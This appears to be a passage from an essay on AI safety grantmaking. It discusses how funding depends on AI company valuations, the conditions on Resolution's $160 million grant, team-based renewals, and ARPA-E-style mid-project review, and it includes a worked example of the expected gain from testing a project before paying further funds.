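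The new donors' money depends on how well the AI companies do. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The prediction assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. Stan points out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' value.

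Chen (2026) begins *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* by asking how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the older funders of AI safety also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit nearly all of the field's supporters at once.

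One commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. Cook and Corlouer's model partly supports that view. In the model, funders should spend less each year when AGI is further off, as it would be if a crash delayed it. But funders could sustain even that lower spending only if they had kept savings outside AI. Otherwise teams would close because their donors had lost money, and researchers looking back might easily mistake those closures for failures of the agendas.

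### What the grants depend on

Resolution's grant shows what a large funder asks for at the start. The organisation was founded in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant in early July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Its own announcement splits the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving, the only funder for now, confirms the total.

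These conditions protect the funder from paying for staff and computers that Resolution cannot use, but they do not depend on whether the research is going well. Resolution could hire excellent people for an agenda that was about to fail. Neither organisation's announcement names a finding that would reduce or end the grant. Such a condition would be awkward to write because one of Resolution's aims is to find obstacles to alignment, so a strong negative result would count as a success.

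Funders have been clearer about what they want to start than about what would make them stop. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP*, listed 21 research areas, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it would "have a high bar". It starred applications of interpretability, the set of techniques that look inside a model, but not work on finding the features that models use to represent concepts. The funder was thus already keener on practical uses of interpretability than on the basic research that DeepMind cut back that year. "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence" had a dagger, but a year later the same funder backed Resolution, which fits this description well, so the high bar did not rule out a very large commitment.

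Coefficient Giving emphasises teams in its renewals. "When we believe in a team, we want to fund them generously," it says, but adds that not every organisation or idea should grow. Its proposed renewal for Epoch AI is more than double what it gave over the previous four years. Backing a team makes it easier for researchers to abandon a bad agenda because they can keep their jobs, as DeepMind's interpretability team did. It also makes it harder for outsiders to see that an agenda has ended, because the grant continues under the same name.

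Donors can also give without any commitment. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share the cost of projects, lets them join and leave whenever they like. A donor can therefore stop as soon as the evidence goes against the research, but may also leave for unrelated reasons.

Funders who approve grants quickly are less likely to set careful conditions. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, and the institute for mathematicians got its approval in 12 days. Grantmakers' time is the scarcest resource. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. That is between $600,000 and $2 million per working week. A grantmaker who spent a week finding out why an old agenda had stalled would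 delay that much in new grants, so it's not surprising that funders publish little about how agendas end.

### How ARPA-E manages its projects

Some funders pay people to keep reviewing projects after funding them. ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy, supports energy technologies that are too risky for most private investors. In a 2020 study, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney described how its managers change projects' budgets and timelines during the work. These managers can respond to news that nobody foresaw when a project began, rather than waiting for a date set in advance, and they can scale a project back instead of either funding it fully or ending it.

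How much this is worth depends on what the manager can learn. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being right and needs two payments of 10, after which it returns 100 if it is right. A funder who promises both payments at the start can expect a net gain of 10. The funder could instead make the second payment only if the team passes a test after the first.

| Test before the second payment | Chance of passing if the agenda is right | Chance of passing if it is wrong | Expected net gain |
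|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.0 |
| Weak test | 90% | 50% | 10.8 |
| Sharp test | 90% | 10% | 13.6 |

The weak test barely helps, because the funder saves some money on wrong agendas but also loses one right agenda in ten. The sharp test loses the same share of right agendas but saves far more money. Hiring targets would help even less than the weak test, since a team may be equally likely to meet them whether its agenda is right or wrong.

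ARPA-E has an advantage because an engineer can measure how much energy a battery stores or how much it costs to make. The test of autoencoders against linear probes also produced measurable results, but a test for a theory of how superintelligent minds behave would be much harder to design.

The example also suggests when close supervision would justify a grantmaker's time. On a $160 million grant with the same proportions, the sharp test would add about $29 million in value and the weak one about $6 million. If a grantmaker spent a year supervising that grant instead of placing $30 million in new grants of the same quality, the funder would give up about $15 million in net gains, so the supervision would be worthwhile only with the sharp test.
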